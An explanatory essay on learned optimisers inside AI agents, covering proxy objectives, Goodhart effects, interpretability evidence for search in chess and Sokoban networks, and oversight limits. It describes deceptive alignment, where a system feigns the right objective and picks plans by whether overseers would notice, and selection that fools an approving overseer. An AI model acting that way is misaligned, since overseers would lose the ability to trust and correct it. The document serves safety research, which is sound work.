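# Unaligned optimisation processes inside trained AI agents, and whether oversight can detect them

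## Agents made of parts, and the people who check them

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a neural network to carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. A capable agent usually starts other programs and new runs of its own network to do part of the work. The network itself may also contain processes that nobody designed. AI safety researchers ask whether any of these parts could end up working towards something that the people in charge of the agent do not want, and whether those people would notice.

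### How training produces a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A text goes in as a list of numbers, the network combines these with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and in a language model the result is a probability for each possible next piece of text. Nobody sets the weights by hand. The developers write down a loss function $L(w)$, which measures how badly a network with weights $w$ does on example data, and then run a procedure called gradient descent. Starting from random weights, it computes for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

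$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $\nabla L(w)$ is the list of slopes, one per weight, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this step a great many times. Because this is a search through possible weights for ones that score well, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call it the base optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The developers choose the loss and the data, but not the method the finished network uses to keep the loss low, and that method is hard to work out from the weights.

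Leading models go through several rounds of this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training (further training after the first run on a very large body of data) and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from larger models alone.

Post-training can also turn a text predictor into something that does an agent's work well. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, had a model answer hard research questions by handing parts of them to sub-agents. They recorded every step, and then ran gradient descent on a smaller model to make it more likely to produce what the records contained. They kept only the main-agent records that ended in a correct answer, and removed those with certain visible faults, such as citations of sources that do not exist. On BrowseComp, a test of finding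 obscure information on the web, the trained model scored 68.1 against 43.4 for the model they started from. (Some of that gain may come from the delegation itself, since the starting model ran without any comparable help in managing its input.)

The filter checks only the final answer and a short list of faults that the researchers knew to look for. Training on the successful records therefore teaches the skill along with any other habits they share.

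### From network to agent

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that reads the text, carries out any tool call in it (such as a search query or a piece of code), adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents do this with little to no human oversight, and lists "delegating tasks to other agents" among the things they ordinarily do.

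An agent delegates work much as it makes any other tool call. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the main agent starts a sub-agent by sending it a message that describes a job. The sub-agent works on the same files, keeps its own conversation and reports back when it finishes (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*). Claude Code and Cursor support the same pattern. According to *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each sub-agent usually has a separate context window (the text that a model can take in at once), a specialised prompt and a short list of permitted tools. A sub-agent can be the same model as the main agent. SearchSwarm's sub-agents, for example, are the same network running again on a fresh input, and they cannot start sub-agents of their own.

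Agents delegate mainly to save space in their context windows. Search results fill a window quickly, so a sub-agent reads them in its own window and returns a summary. How much this helps depends on the task. Anthropic reported that a lead agent with sub-agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on its internal research evaluation. But on randomly drawn programming tasks, Lyu and colleagues found that a run with sub-agents could cost 3.8 times as much as a single agent's, while the resulting program passed only some 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but the two results are compatible because research splits into independent pieces more easily than programming does. For the same reason, one should expect agents to delegate most in research.

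"Subprocess" here means any part of an agent that does some of its computation. Some subprocesses are spawned processes, such as crawlers, searches and sub-agents, which the agent starts on purpose while it runs. Training may have built others into the weights, and these have no start message or log of what they did.

### A research agent and its two helpers

Suppose a user asks a research agent for a report on how well heat pumps warm houses in cold climates. The agent starts two processes.

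- A web crawler fetches pages, follows their links, gives each page a relevance score and returns the fifty pages with the highest scores.
- A search over draft plans generates a few hundred outlines of the report, each with its own selection of topics and sources. It scores every outline by predicting how highly the user would rate the finished report, and returns the best one.

The agent then writes the report from the pages and the plan. The user wants a true and useful report, but neither score measures that. Each is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that agrees with the real aim in ordinary cases but can diverge from it when a process optimises hard for the stand-in. A manufacturer's sales page may be extremely relevant to heat pumps in cold climates even if it is misleading, and an outline that promises good news may well please its reader even if the news is wrong.

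Something close to the crawler's half of this has happened. Human testers of Anthropic's research system noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms, which are sites that produce pages in bulk to rank high in search engines, over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic papers. The engineers largely dealt with this by adding advice about source quality to the prompts. The case shows that a real research agent relied on the wrong signal until human testers noticed, but a crude preference for high-ranking pages is enough to explain the fault, without a sub-agent that has plans of its own.

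### What "aligned" means, and what an overseer does

An AI system is aligned with a person when it works towards what that person wants. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes alignment as making AI meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", and notes that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. The word "intended" matters because people leave most of what they want unsaid. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of the instruction "buy me new shoes". The speaker also has a shoe size, a budget and perhaps a date in mind, but an agent could ignore all three and still follow the instruction literally.

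An optimiser is, roughly, a system that searches for options that score well on an objective it represents internally. It is unaligned if that objective differs from what its overseer wants in a way that affects its choices. Alignment is separate from competence, so an unaligned crawler could be fast and thorough, and its thoroughness would make matters worse. A crawler that crashes on every second page is broken, but that doesn't make it unaligned.

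The overseer is the person who judges what an agent or one of its parts does, with or without AI assistance. An overseer can rate outputs during training to shape the weights, or approve, correct or stop the agent during use. Much of this work is already partly automated. Anthropic had a language model grade each research output for factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and sensible use of tools, but human testers spotted the content farms.

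### Where an overseer could look

The final report is the easiest place to look, because it is one document and a careful reader can check its claims. But the reader cannot see everything the system left out along the way, such as the page that the crawler ranked fifty-first. Even an obvious fault in the report may be hard to trace back. Users told Anthropic that its agents were missing obvious information, and the engineers could not tell whether bad queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools were to blame. They found out only after adding full tracing of the agents' runs.

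An overseer could instead inspect the output of each subprocess, namely the crawler's ranked list and the winning plan. SearchSwarm's main agent is in roughly this position, because it writes a brief and gets back a report without seeing the steps in between. Lan and colleagues therefore require sub-agents to attach a source to every important conclusion, since otherwise the main agent could not tell a well-supported finding from an invented one. This is a sensible rule against false claims, but it does much less to prevent omissions, because every sentence in a report can be correctly cited even if the report leaves out the one field study in which the heat pumps failed.

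That leaves the internal steps of each subprocess, such as which links the crawler followed, how it arrived at a score, and which plans the search rejected and why. For spawned processes, checking these steps mostly means keeping logs and having someone read them, though privacy can limit what is read. Anthropic, for example, monitors patterns in its agents' decisions but not the contents of individual conversations, to protect its users' privacy. A process inside the weights is harder to check because its steps are multiplications of unlabelled numbers, which a log of the agent's messages and tool calls does not record. Each further layer of checking also means paying for more of reviewers' time.

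### Arthur and Hugh

One can go further and build the agent around the overseer's judgement. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this in 2014 with a pair of characters: Hugh, a human overseer, and Arthur, an AI agent. For each action open to him, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give it if Hugh considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In symbols, with $R(a)$ for Hugh's considered rating of action $a$:

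$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

Christiano calls such an agent approval-directed and contrasts it with a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever action it expects to bring about some outcome. Hugh does not have to rate every action, because Arthur predicts his ratings and can consult him when it expects him to approve of being consulted. An approval-directed research agent would start the crawler because it predicts that Hugh, after long thought, would rate that step above the alternatives.

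The ratings have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose Arthur must cross a bridge or take a detour. He thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. Suppose Hugh instead rates the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge would collapse, because it takes only a little longer, and still rates crossing 1 if the bridge holds and 0 if it collapses. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.

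Christiano's main argument for the design is that its failures are mild. If Hugh is bored and rates proposals carelessly, Arthur does careless work, which Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error and continue. The design also limits how well Arthur can perform. He acts only on what looks good to both of them, so at chess he plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if he could find better ones. To address this, Christiano proposes improving Hugh's judgment step by step with the help of AI assistants.

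This does not obviously remove a weakness that critics have pointed out, which is that a search over enough possible actions will eventually find one whose description fools Hugh into approving it. Arthur may also run searches to predict Hugh's ratings, and those could be goal-directed even if his outward choices are not. Christiano responded by proposing internal approval-direction, in which Hugh's approval governs Arthur's internal steps as well.

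### Where the question came from

Several people reached the problem of unaligned parts by different routes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote of "optimization daemons", optimisers that arise inside a system under heavy optimisation. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* gives the example of natural selection, which favoured DNA that copied itself and in the process produced human brains, but human aims no longer reliably track the copying of DNA. Christiano reached the problem through design, by asking what goes on inside Arthur. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant named it "subsystem alignment" in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of what theory lacks for agents that are part of the world they act on. Such an agent, they write, "might spin up other optimizers as subroutines, either intentionally or unintentionally". In the version MIRI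 published, they guess that subgoals an AI starts explicitly may not be so difficult to align, and they consider optimisers that turn up inside a search harder. Hubinger and colleagues took up that harder case for neural networks in June 2019. They replaced "daemon", which they thought misleading and too suggestive of human beings, with "mesa-optimiser", meaning a learned optimiser. They judged that the systems of that time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and did not claim to know whether later systems would.

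Three questions remain. How can a part of an agent, whether the agent started it or training produced it, come to optimise for something the agent's designers did not want? Would an overseer who checked every part detect this? And how much speed and capability does an agent lose when humans must review its decisions?

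## When a part of an agent counts as an optimiser

The research agent's crawler and its search over draft plans both return whatever scores highest. The network that drives the agent may or may not do something similar in its own layers. A part can have the wrong objective only if it has an objective, and whether it has one depends on how it works internally.

### Search guided by an objective

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or similar things, looking for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Write $C$ for the candidates that the system actually generates and $f$ for the score it gives them. An optimiser then acts on

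$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x \in C} f(x)$$

or on something close to it. $C$ may be a tiny fraction of what is possible, but it needs more than one member, and $f$ has to exist inside the system as something the selection depends on.

The definition depends on how a system produces its answers, so two systems can behave identically even though only one is an optimiser. Suppose a navigation program computes the quickest route between any two of 10,000 places. Someone runs it on every pair (about 100 million of them) and stores the answers in a table. The table gives the same answer as the program to every question. But the program is an optimiser because it compares routes by travel time, and the table isn't, because it just fetches a stored entry. If a bridge closes and someone marks the closure on the map, the program will find a way round, but the table will still return routes over the bridge.

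An optimiser works out what to do from its objective each time, so the objective is a good guide to what it will do in untested conditions. This also holds when the objective is bad. For example, a route planner given the wrong destination will still find a way there if a bridge is closed.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a learned optimiser actually uses from its "behavioural objective", which is the one an ideal observer would infer from its actions. Inferring an objective from behaviour, without examining the internals, can't show that a system is an optimiser, because everything has a behavioural objective. For example, a brick can be described as maximising a function that equals 1 when the brick does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, which is true but doesn't help predict what the brick will do.

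### Optimised, optimising, unaligned, and modelling the overseer

A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer chose its shape for that purpose. Hubinger and colleagues describe the cap as optimised by its designer but not itself an optimiser. The same is true of many neural networks. Gradient descent selects an image classifier's weights for low error, but the classifier need not search for anything when it labels a photograph. Every trained network is optimised, so training a network hard towards some goal doesn't by itself show that the network has a goal.

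An optimiser need not be unaligned. A navigation program that minimises travel time is aligned with a driver in a hurry but unaligned with one who would rather stay off motorways, though even then it is only a nuisance.

A system may also model its overseer, meaning that it represents what the overseer knows, will check or will approve of, and its choices depend on this. The search over draft plans does this a little, since it scores each outline by predicting the user's rating. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, does it a great deal by design, so modelling the overseer is not a sign of bad intent. It becomes worrying in an unaligned optimiser, which could then rank its plans partly by whether anyone would notice them. Hubinger and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" for the extreme case, in which a capable system with the wrong objective behaves as if it had the right one because this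 serves its own objective.

An argument from "training optimised this network" to "this network will try to fool its overseer" therefore needs three steps, each with its own evidence.

### Harder cases

A thermostat isn't an optimiser, even though it stores a target temperature that looks like an objective. It only compares one reading with the target and switches the heating on or off, without generating or scoring any candidates. A more advanced thermostat might simulate several heating schedules for the night and pick the cheapest one that reaches 20 degrees by morning. This would be an optimiser, though the people in the house might never notice the difference.

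The crawler is harder to classify. Even with a fixed ranking rule, it compares possible outputs on a score that it represents explicitly, so it meets the definition read literally. So does any program that sorts a list and returns the first entry, because the definition sets no minimum amount of search. It seems best to accept that this crawler is an optimiser in a trivial sense and to ask what it searches through. It searches through pages that already exist, and it doesn't compute what would happen if it took different actions.

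A crawler with more freedom could fill in forms, register accounts and write to site owners. If it planned which sites to act on by predicting how many high-scoring pages each course of action would bring back, it would be an optimiser on any reading. The relevance score would be the same as before, but the candidates would now be actions that affect other people.

Humans are the most common example in discussions of learned optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues contrast them with plants, which only carry out heuristics that evolution has already selected. Human brains also plan, which lets people do things with no evolutionary precedent, such as building computers or deciding not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues present this as an evocative analogy and don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. One reason for caution is that their definition, read strictly, requires a single function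 that scores the options. People compare plans, but nobody has found such a function in the brain. A person may also spend Monday looking for a flat and Tuesday organising a conference, with most of both days running on habit. It is safer to describe a human as a system that sometimes runs searches, for objectives that change, than as an optimiser with one objective.

### Where the definition gives no clear verdict

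Some systems follow rules and call a search when a rule tells them to. If an agent consists of a thousand if-then rules, one of which starts the navigation program, then the navigation program is an optimiser and the other rules are not. What about the agent as a whole? Hubinger and colleagues say that by "mesa-optimiser" they mean a network that runs an optimisation process, and not a sub-agent that emerges inside one. This works well for a network that does nothing except search. It fits badly if one part of the network sets subgoals by rule of thumb and another part searches for ways to reach them. ("Learned optimiser" is the looser term in this respect, since it also covers a searching part.)

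Language models raise the same difficulty in another form. An agent can write out three plans, state a criterion and choose the plan that best meets it. The agent has then searched, even if no single pass through its network involved any search. Written plans are easier for an overseer to check than plans encoded in the weights, at least if the text reflects what actually determines the choice.

The phrase "explicitly represented" is also a problem, because a system might reliably produce short paths just because they finish computing first, even though no part of it represents length. A network in the experiments on the puzzle game Sokoban has almost exactly this property.

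Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimiser" exists, which makes it hard to tell whether a given model is one. They also assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

### Do trained networks search at all?

Sceptics think the whole picture may be wrong about the systems that matter. It assumes that a network contains a search with a separable objective, which is a very specific guess about how intelligence works, and little is known about that. Computation is also limited. A network that can perform only $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations cannot go through $10^{100}$ plans. It might consider ten plans or even a million, but then most of the selection happens in whatever process proposes those plans, and the objective only determines the final choice.

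Suppose a system scores proposed plans perfectly and picks the best, and that the plans' quality is independent and normally distributed. The best of 10 plans is then on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of a million is 4.9 better. If the scores correlate with true quality at only 0.5, these gains halve. Going from a hundred plans to a million takes ten thousand times as many plans and doesn't quite double the gain. So the sceptics are right that improving the proposals soon matters more than adding to their number. But 2.5 standard deviations is a large gain from a hundred plans, and a training procedure that rewards performance could be expected to produce systems that exploit it to some extent.

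The contrast between search and heuristics is also less sharp than it sounds. Many route-finding programs use a method called A*. For each partial route $n$ it adds the distance travelled so far, $g(n)$, to an estimate of the distance remaining, $h(n)$, and it always extends the partial route with the lowest total:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

The program can use the straight-line distance to the goal as its estimate $h$. With a poor estimate, it explores half the map, and with a nearly perfect one, it heads almost directly for the goal. It is searching in both cases, but in the second the heuristic determines nearly every step. A network could combine search and heuristics in any proportion. The proportion matters for safety because we can redirect a general search by giving it a new goal, but may also have to replace heuristics tuned to the old one.

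Another objection accepts that some networks search but denies that the danger must come from search. Suppose the research agent has learned to take figures about products from their manufacturers. This rule worked well in training, where those figures were accurate. Then a user asks about heat pumps in cold climates, where the manufacturers' figures overstate performance. The agent starts a crawler, which successfully finds the manufacturers' pages, but the report is wrong because the agent followed a bad rule, and that rule does no searching itself. This objection seems correct, and it means that a check for unaligned optimisers alone would miss some competent misbehaviour.

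Others reply that some tasks seem to need search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, but the best programs for chess, Go and shogi all had a hand-written tree search. They thought that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search, which made chess an obvious place to look for learned search.

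### How to look for a plan inside a network

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict something from these activations, such as the move the network will make after its next one. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test this, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

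*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network "causally represents" a plan if a simple probe can read the plan off the activations and editing the activations changes the plan accordingly. Search also requires the system to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. Only search in this sense would satisfy the definition of an optimiser, so showing that a network causally represents a plan does not establish that it is one.

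### Chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. The complete engine is plainly an optimiser. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the tree search. The network alone picks a move in a single pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

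The network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position with a different best move, then copied one square's activations from it into a run on the original. Most squares made little difference, but the square where the player's second move would land (the third move, counting the opponent's reply) had a large effect. Overwriting it in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The researchers also found a single number, out of about 1.5 million of its type, that controls how much information passes from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an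 untrained copy of the network.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, at least in hard positions that the network gets right, but it isn't evidence of search. Jenner and colleagues say that they did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, as one would expect if the later moves of both lines affect the choice. Cruz also found faint traces of the seventh move, but could not say whether any of these results reflected true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

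A later result makes it harder to call the network an optimiser. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 hard puzzles, an earlier layer gave the winning move but the final output was different. The look-ahead was working in these positions, with much the same pattern of effects that Jenner and colleagues had found. But 87.3% of the puzzles called for a sacrifice, and the last layers tend to favour cautious moves. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

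The network's second output estimates who will win from a given position. In 97.0% of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network played. So the network can score positions and look ahead, but its choice of move doesn't follow the score. With enough of the hand-written tree search on top, the full engine does find the winning moves, so the engine is the optimiser here and the network is mostly a very good source of candidate moves.

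### Sokoban

In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network of 1.29 million weights on the game by rewarding it for good results, without giving it the rules or a planning procedure. In their 2024 experiments a probe predicted the direction of box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the activations to redirect a box succeeded 49.3% of the time on average, or 82.5% if they counted any alternative direction that did not get the box stuck. When they stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

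The network also tended to walk in circles early in a level, although every step reduced its reward. Forcing it to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, which suggests that the circling gave it more time to compute. Still, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search, because they could find no representation of how good each plan was.

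The group changed its view after analysing the network in more detail. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that certain grids of activations hold the plan directly. A high number at a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. The weights between these grids extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another path can replace it. When two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the weights that connect the two directions, both paths stayed active at once. Wiping the memory of the 59 grids that hold paths lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. They also found the main structures in four more networks that they trained independently.

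The researchers conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. Their case for search is strong, because the network builds rival paths, prunes some and selects among the rest. The objective is less clear. They liken the strength of a path's activation to an estimate of its value, but the training reward penalises every step and the activations do not record path length. The network tends to take short paths only because they connect box and target sooner, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer of two paths. It seems more reasonable to count the network as a learned optimiser, with an objective close to "boxes on targets" that differs harmlessly from the reward, than to exclude it because half of the objective is not explicitly represented. This is the clearest case among these experiments, but the network is tiny and the game has four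 possible moves.

### Rhymes in language models

Whether modern AI agents internally optimise for a goal is unresolved, as Taufeeque and colleagues note. The nearest evidence from language models comes from rhyming poetry. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku settles on a candidate rhyme before starting a line and writes towards it, rather than choosing the last word only when it gets there. The researchers took a finished line, traced which internal features (patterns of activations that researchers can label with a meaning) had contributed to it, and found features for the rhyme word already active at the preceding line break. Their evidence was causal, but Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations hold only for the particular prompt.

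Attempts to repeat this on open models have given mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line and amplified those for another rhyme. Larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, switched to the new rhyme. But when an unsteered model finished a line that the steered model had begun, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The steered model had apparently fitted the middle words only loosely to the new rhyme.

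*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the second rhyme word from activations at the line break. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, the signal was clear only in the largest model. *What's the plan?* (2026), which uses different measures and also covers question answering, reports some planning even in the smallest models it examined, and more in models trained to follow instructions. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a stress test on open models, found that changes at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. That test looked only at features that directly write a rhyme word, so it would have missed a plan stored in another form.

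At most, these experiments show that a language model plans in the sense of Taufeeque and colleagues, meaning that it represents a future word and that representation affects what it writes. None of them shows a model scoring several endings against an objective. Rhyme is unusually easy to study, so a research agent's network could do much more than these experiments show without anyone having seen it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) attributes this ease to the amount of poetry on the web, which gave the models distinct features for rhyme sounds. The same study looked for comparable features for types of code and for cooking and found none, so its method could not be applied there. A plan for a report on heat pumps has no rhyme sound to look for, so an overseer who searched for such a plan with these tools and found nothing would have learned very little.

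## How a search or crawler the agent starts can work against it

Researchers need probes and edited activations to find out whether a network holds a plan. A crawler's objective is much easier to discover, because the agent that starts the crawler specifies what it should look for. The crawler can still work against the agent if that objective differs from the agent's reason for starting it.

### Handing over a proxy

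The research agent cannot hand its whole task to the crawler, because a crawler that scored each page by how much it would improve the report would have to write most of the report itself. The agent therefore gives it a smaller task, such as "find pages relevant to heat pumps in cold climates".

*Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that builds houses. It should not start a helper that cares only about stairs, but giving the helper the whole job would be pointless. The helper should care about stairs only as parts of houses, so its subgoal has to "point back" to the main goal without containing it. Demski and Garrabrant leave open how to arrange this, and ask how an agent could get a helper to do X rather than merely convince the rest of the system that it is doing X. The search over draft plans already has this problem, since an outline that merely convinces the user scores as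 well as a good one.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought this too pessimistic in a comment on abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), the forum version of the same argument. He said that he treats writing a post as a subgoal and rarely thinks about his wider aims while writing, yet he doesn't polish every sentence for ever. A subgoal can come with a time limit, a short list of permitted actions or a restriction to normal strategies. These limits restrict how hard a process can optimise the proxy, though they don't make the proxy more accurate.

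### The crawler in numbers

Let $V$ be a page's true value to the report, and suppose $V$ is normally distributed across the available pages with mean 0 and variance 1. The crawler can measure only a score $U = V + X$, where $X$ is an independent normal error with variance $s^2$. It scores $n$ pages and picks the one with the highest $U$.

Write $m(n)$ for the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal numbers. The scores have standard deviation $\sqrt{1+s^2}$, so the winning score is on average $m(n)\sqrt{1+s^2}$. Only a share $1/(1+s^2)$ of the variance in scores comes from true value, and with normal distributions a page's expected true value is that same share of its score. Multiplying the two gives

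$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{best}}] = \frac{m(n)}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

For 1,000 pages, $m(n)$ is about 3.24. If $s = 1$, so that errors are as large as the true differences between pages, the highest-scoring page has an expected score of 4.6 and an expected true value of 2.3. A crawler that scored pages without error would have found a page with an expected true value of 3.2.

The gap between the winning page's score and its true value grows with the number of pages searched, $n$. It is 1.1 for 10 pages, 1.8 for 100 and 2.3 for 1,000. With errors of this kind, the winner's true value also grows, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ for large $n$, so searching more pages still finds better ones.

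This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The usual remedy is to shrink each score towards the average, and to shrink noisier scores more. Here that means halving every score, so the chosen page is no longer expected to be worth less than its score, but the ranking stays the same. Shrinking can also improve the ranking if some kinds of page have noisier scores than others. Suppose 500 of the pages are academic papers with $s = 0.5$ and 500 are commercial pages with $s = 2$, and both kinds are equally good on average. The page with the highest raw score is then nearly always commercial, and its expected value is about 1.4. The best-scoring paper is worth about 2.7 on average, and a crawler that shrinks each score according to the type of page will usually find it.

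### When more searching makes things worse

The calculation assumes that errors are normally distributed, so very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that one page in 500 uses a trick that adds 10 points to its score, whatever the page contains. Everything else stays as before, with $s = 1$.

| Pages searched | Winner's true value, normal errors only | Winner's true value, with the trick |
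|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

A crawler that looks at 10 pages will probably not find one that uses the trick. A crawler that looks at 1,000 has an 86% chance of finding at least one, which it then selects. Someone who tested this crawler on small searches would see its results improve steadily and have no reason to expect the drop on larger ones.

In this example every trick is worth the same 10 points, so a crawler that found hundreds of tricked pages could start to pick out the better ones among them. It couldn't do this if errors were heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, because there would always be a bigger trick further out. A page with a score of 6 might have a value of 3 and an error of 3, or an average value of 0 and an error of 6. If value and error are both standard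 normal, the first is about 8,100 times as likely as the second. But if value is still normal and the density of large errors falls only as $1/x^4$, the second is five or six times as likely as the first.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for a process that accepts any option scoring above a threshold, as the threshold rises without limit. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail is heavy enough compared with the value's, the expected value of the accepted options falls back to that of an option chosen at random. If the error has a light tail and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern when the process picks the highest-scoring of $n$ options and value has an upper limit. As $n$ grows, the chosen option's value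 approaches that limit if the errors are normal, and levels off below it if they have somewhat heavier (Laplace) tails. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the chosen option ends up no better than average.

Selection can also do worse than chance. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error follows a power law, the score can become negatively correlated with the goal among the highest-scoring options, so that further optimisation does harm. Heavy tails aren't necessary if the error depends on an option's true value. Gui and colleagues show that even normally distributed errors can make selection worse than random choice if they are largest for the worst options. The web may well meet this condition, because its worthless pages include both abandoned ones and ones built solely to rank. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a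 case with dependent errors in which the goal declines faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of the usual rule.

The search over draft plans can turn in the same way. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the wrong ones catch up at roughly

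$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct ($c$) and wrong ($w$) answers. Suppose sound outlines score one point higher than flattering ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1 against 1.3. Then $n^\star$ is about 260, which is about as many outlines as the research agent's search generates. If the flattering outlines have a standard deviation of 1.5, it is only 7.

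### How bad real scores are

Kwa and colleagues examined two language-model scorers of the kind used in training and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, though they caution that the errors are probably not independent of quality. Gui and colleagues tested learned scorers on several kinds of question with checkable answers. Failures among the highest-scoring answers were rare, and all occurred in code generation. These results are fairly reassuring about a search over a model's own drafts, but less so about a crawler, because many web pages come from people competing for a high score, unlike the models that wrote the drafts in these tests.

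Gui and colleagues also show why ordinary tests of a score can miss the problem. When a process picks the best of 64 options, about half of its choices come from the top 1% of scores, and that 1% barely affects an average over all options.

One defence is to optimise less. *Embedded Agency* describes a quantiliser, which chooses at random from the top fraction $f$ of a trusted pool. If the average error in the pool is at most $c$, the expected overestimate of the quantiliser's choice is at most $c/f$. In the example with the trick, a random choice among the top 50 of 1,000 pages lands on a tricked page about 4% of the time, and its expected value is 1.4, compared with 0.6 for the top page. The research agent's crawler returns fifty pages, so the agent already gets some of this protection if it doesn't rely only on the first. Softer selection doesn't fully solve the problem, though. *Best-of-N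 Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as a robot controller chose among more candidate actions, it increasingly favoured ones with over-optimistic scores. Choosing at random, with more weight on high-scoring actions, helped only modestly, and no single setting worked best for both safety and task success.

### Three crawlers

The only problem with the crawler so far is that it judges pages badly. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the gap as "a property of the proxy, not the optimizer's intent". Whether a crawler also has reasons to keep running or to acquire resources depends on what else it can do.

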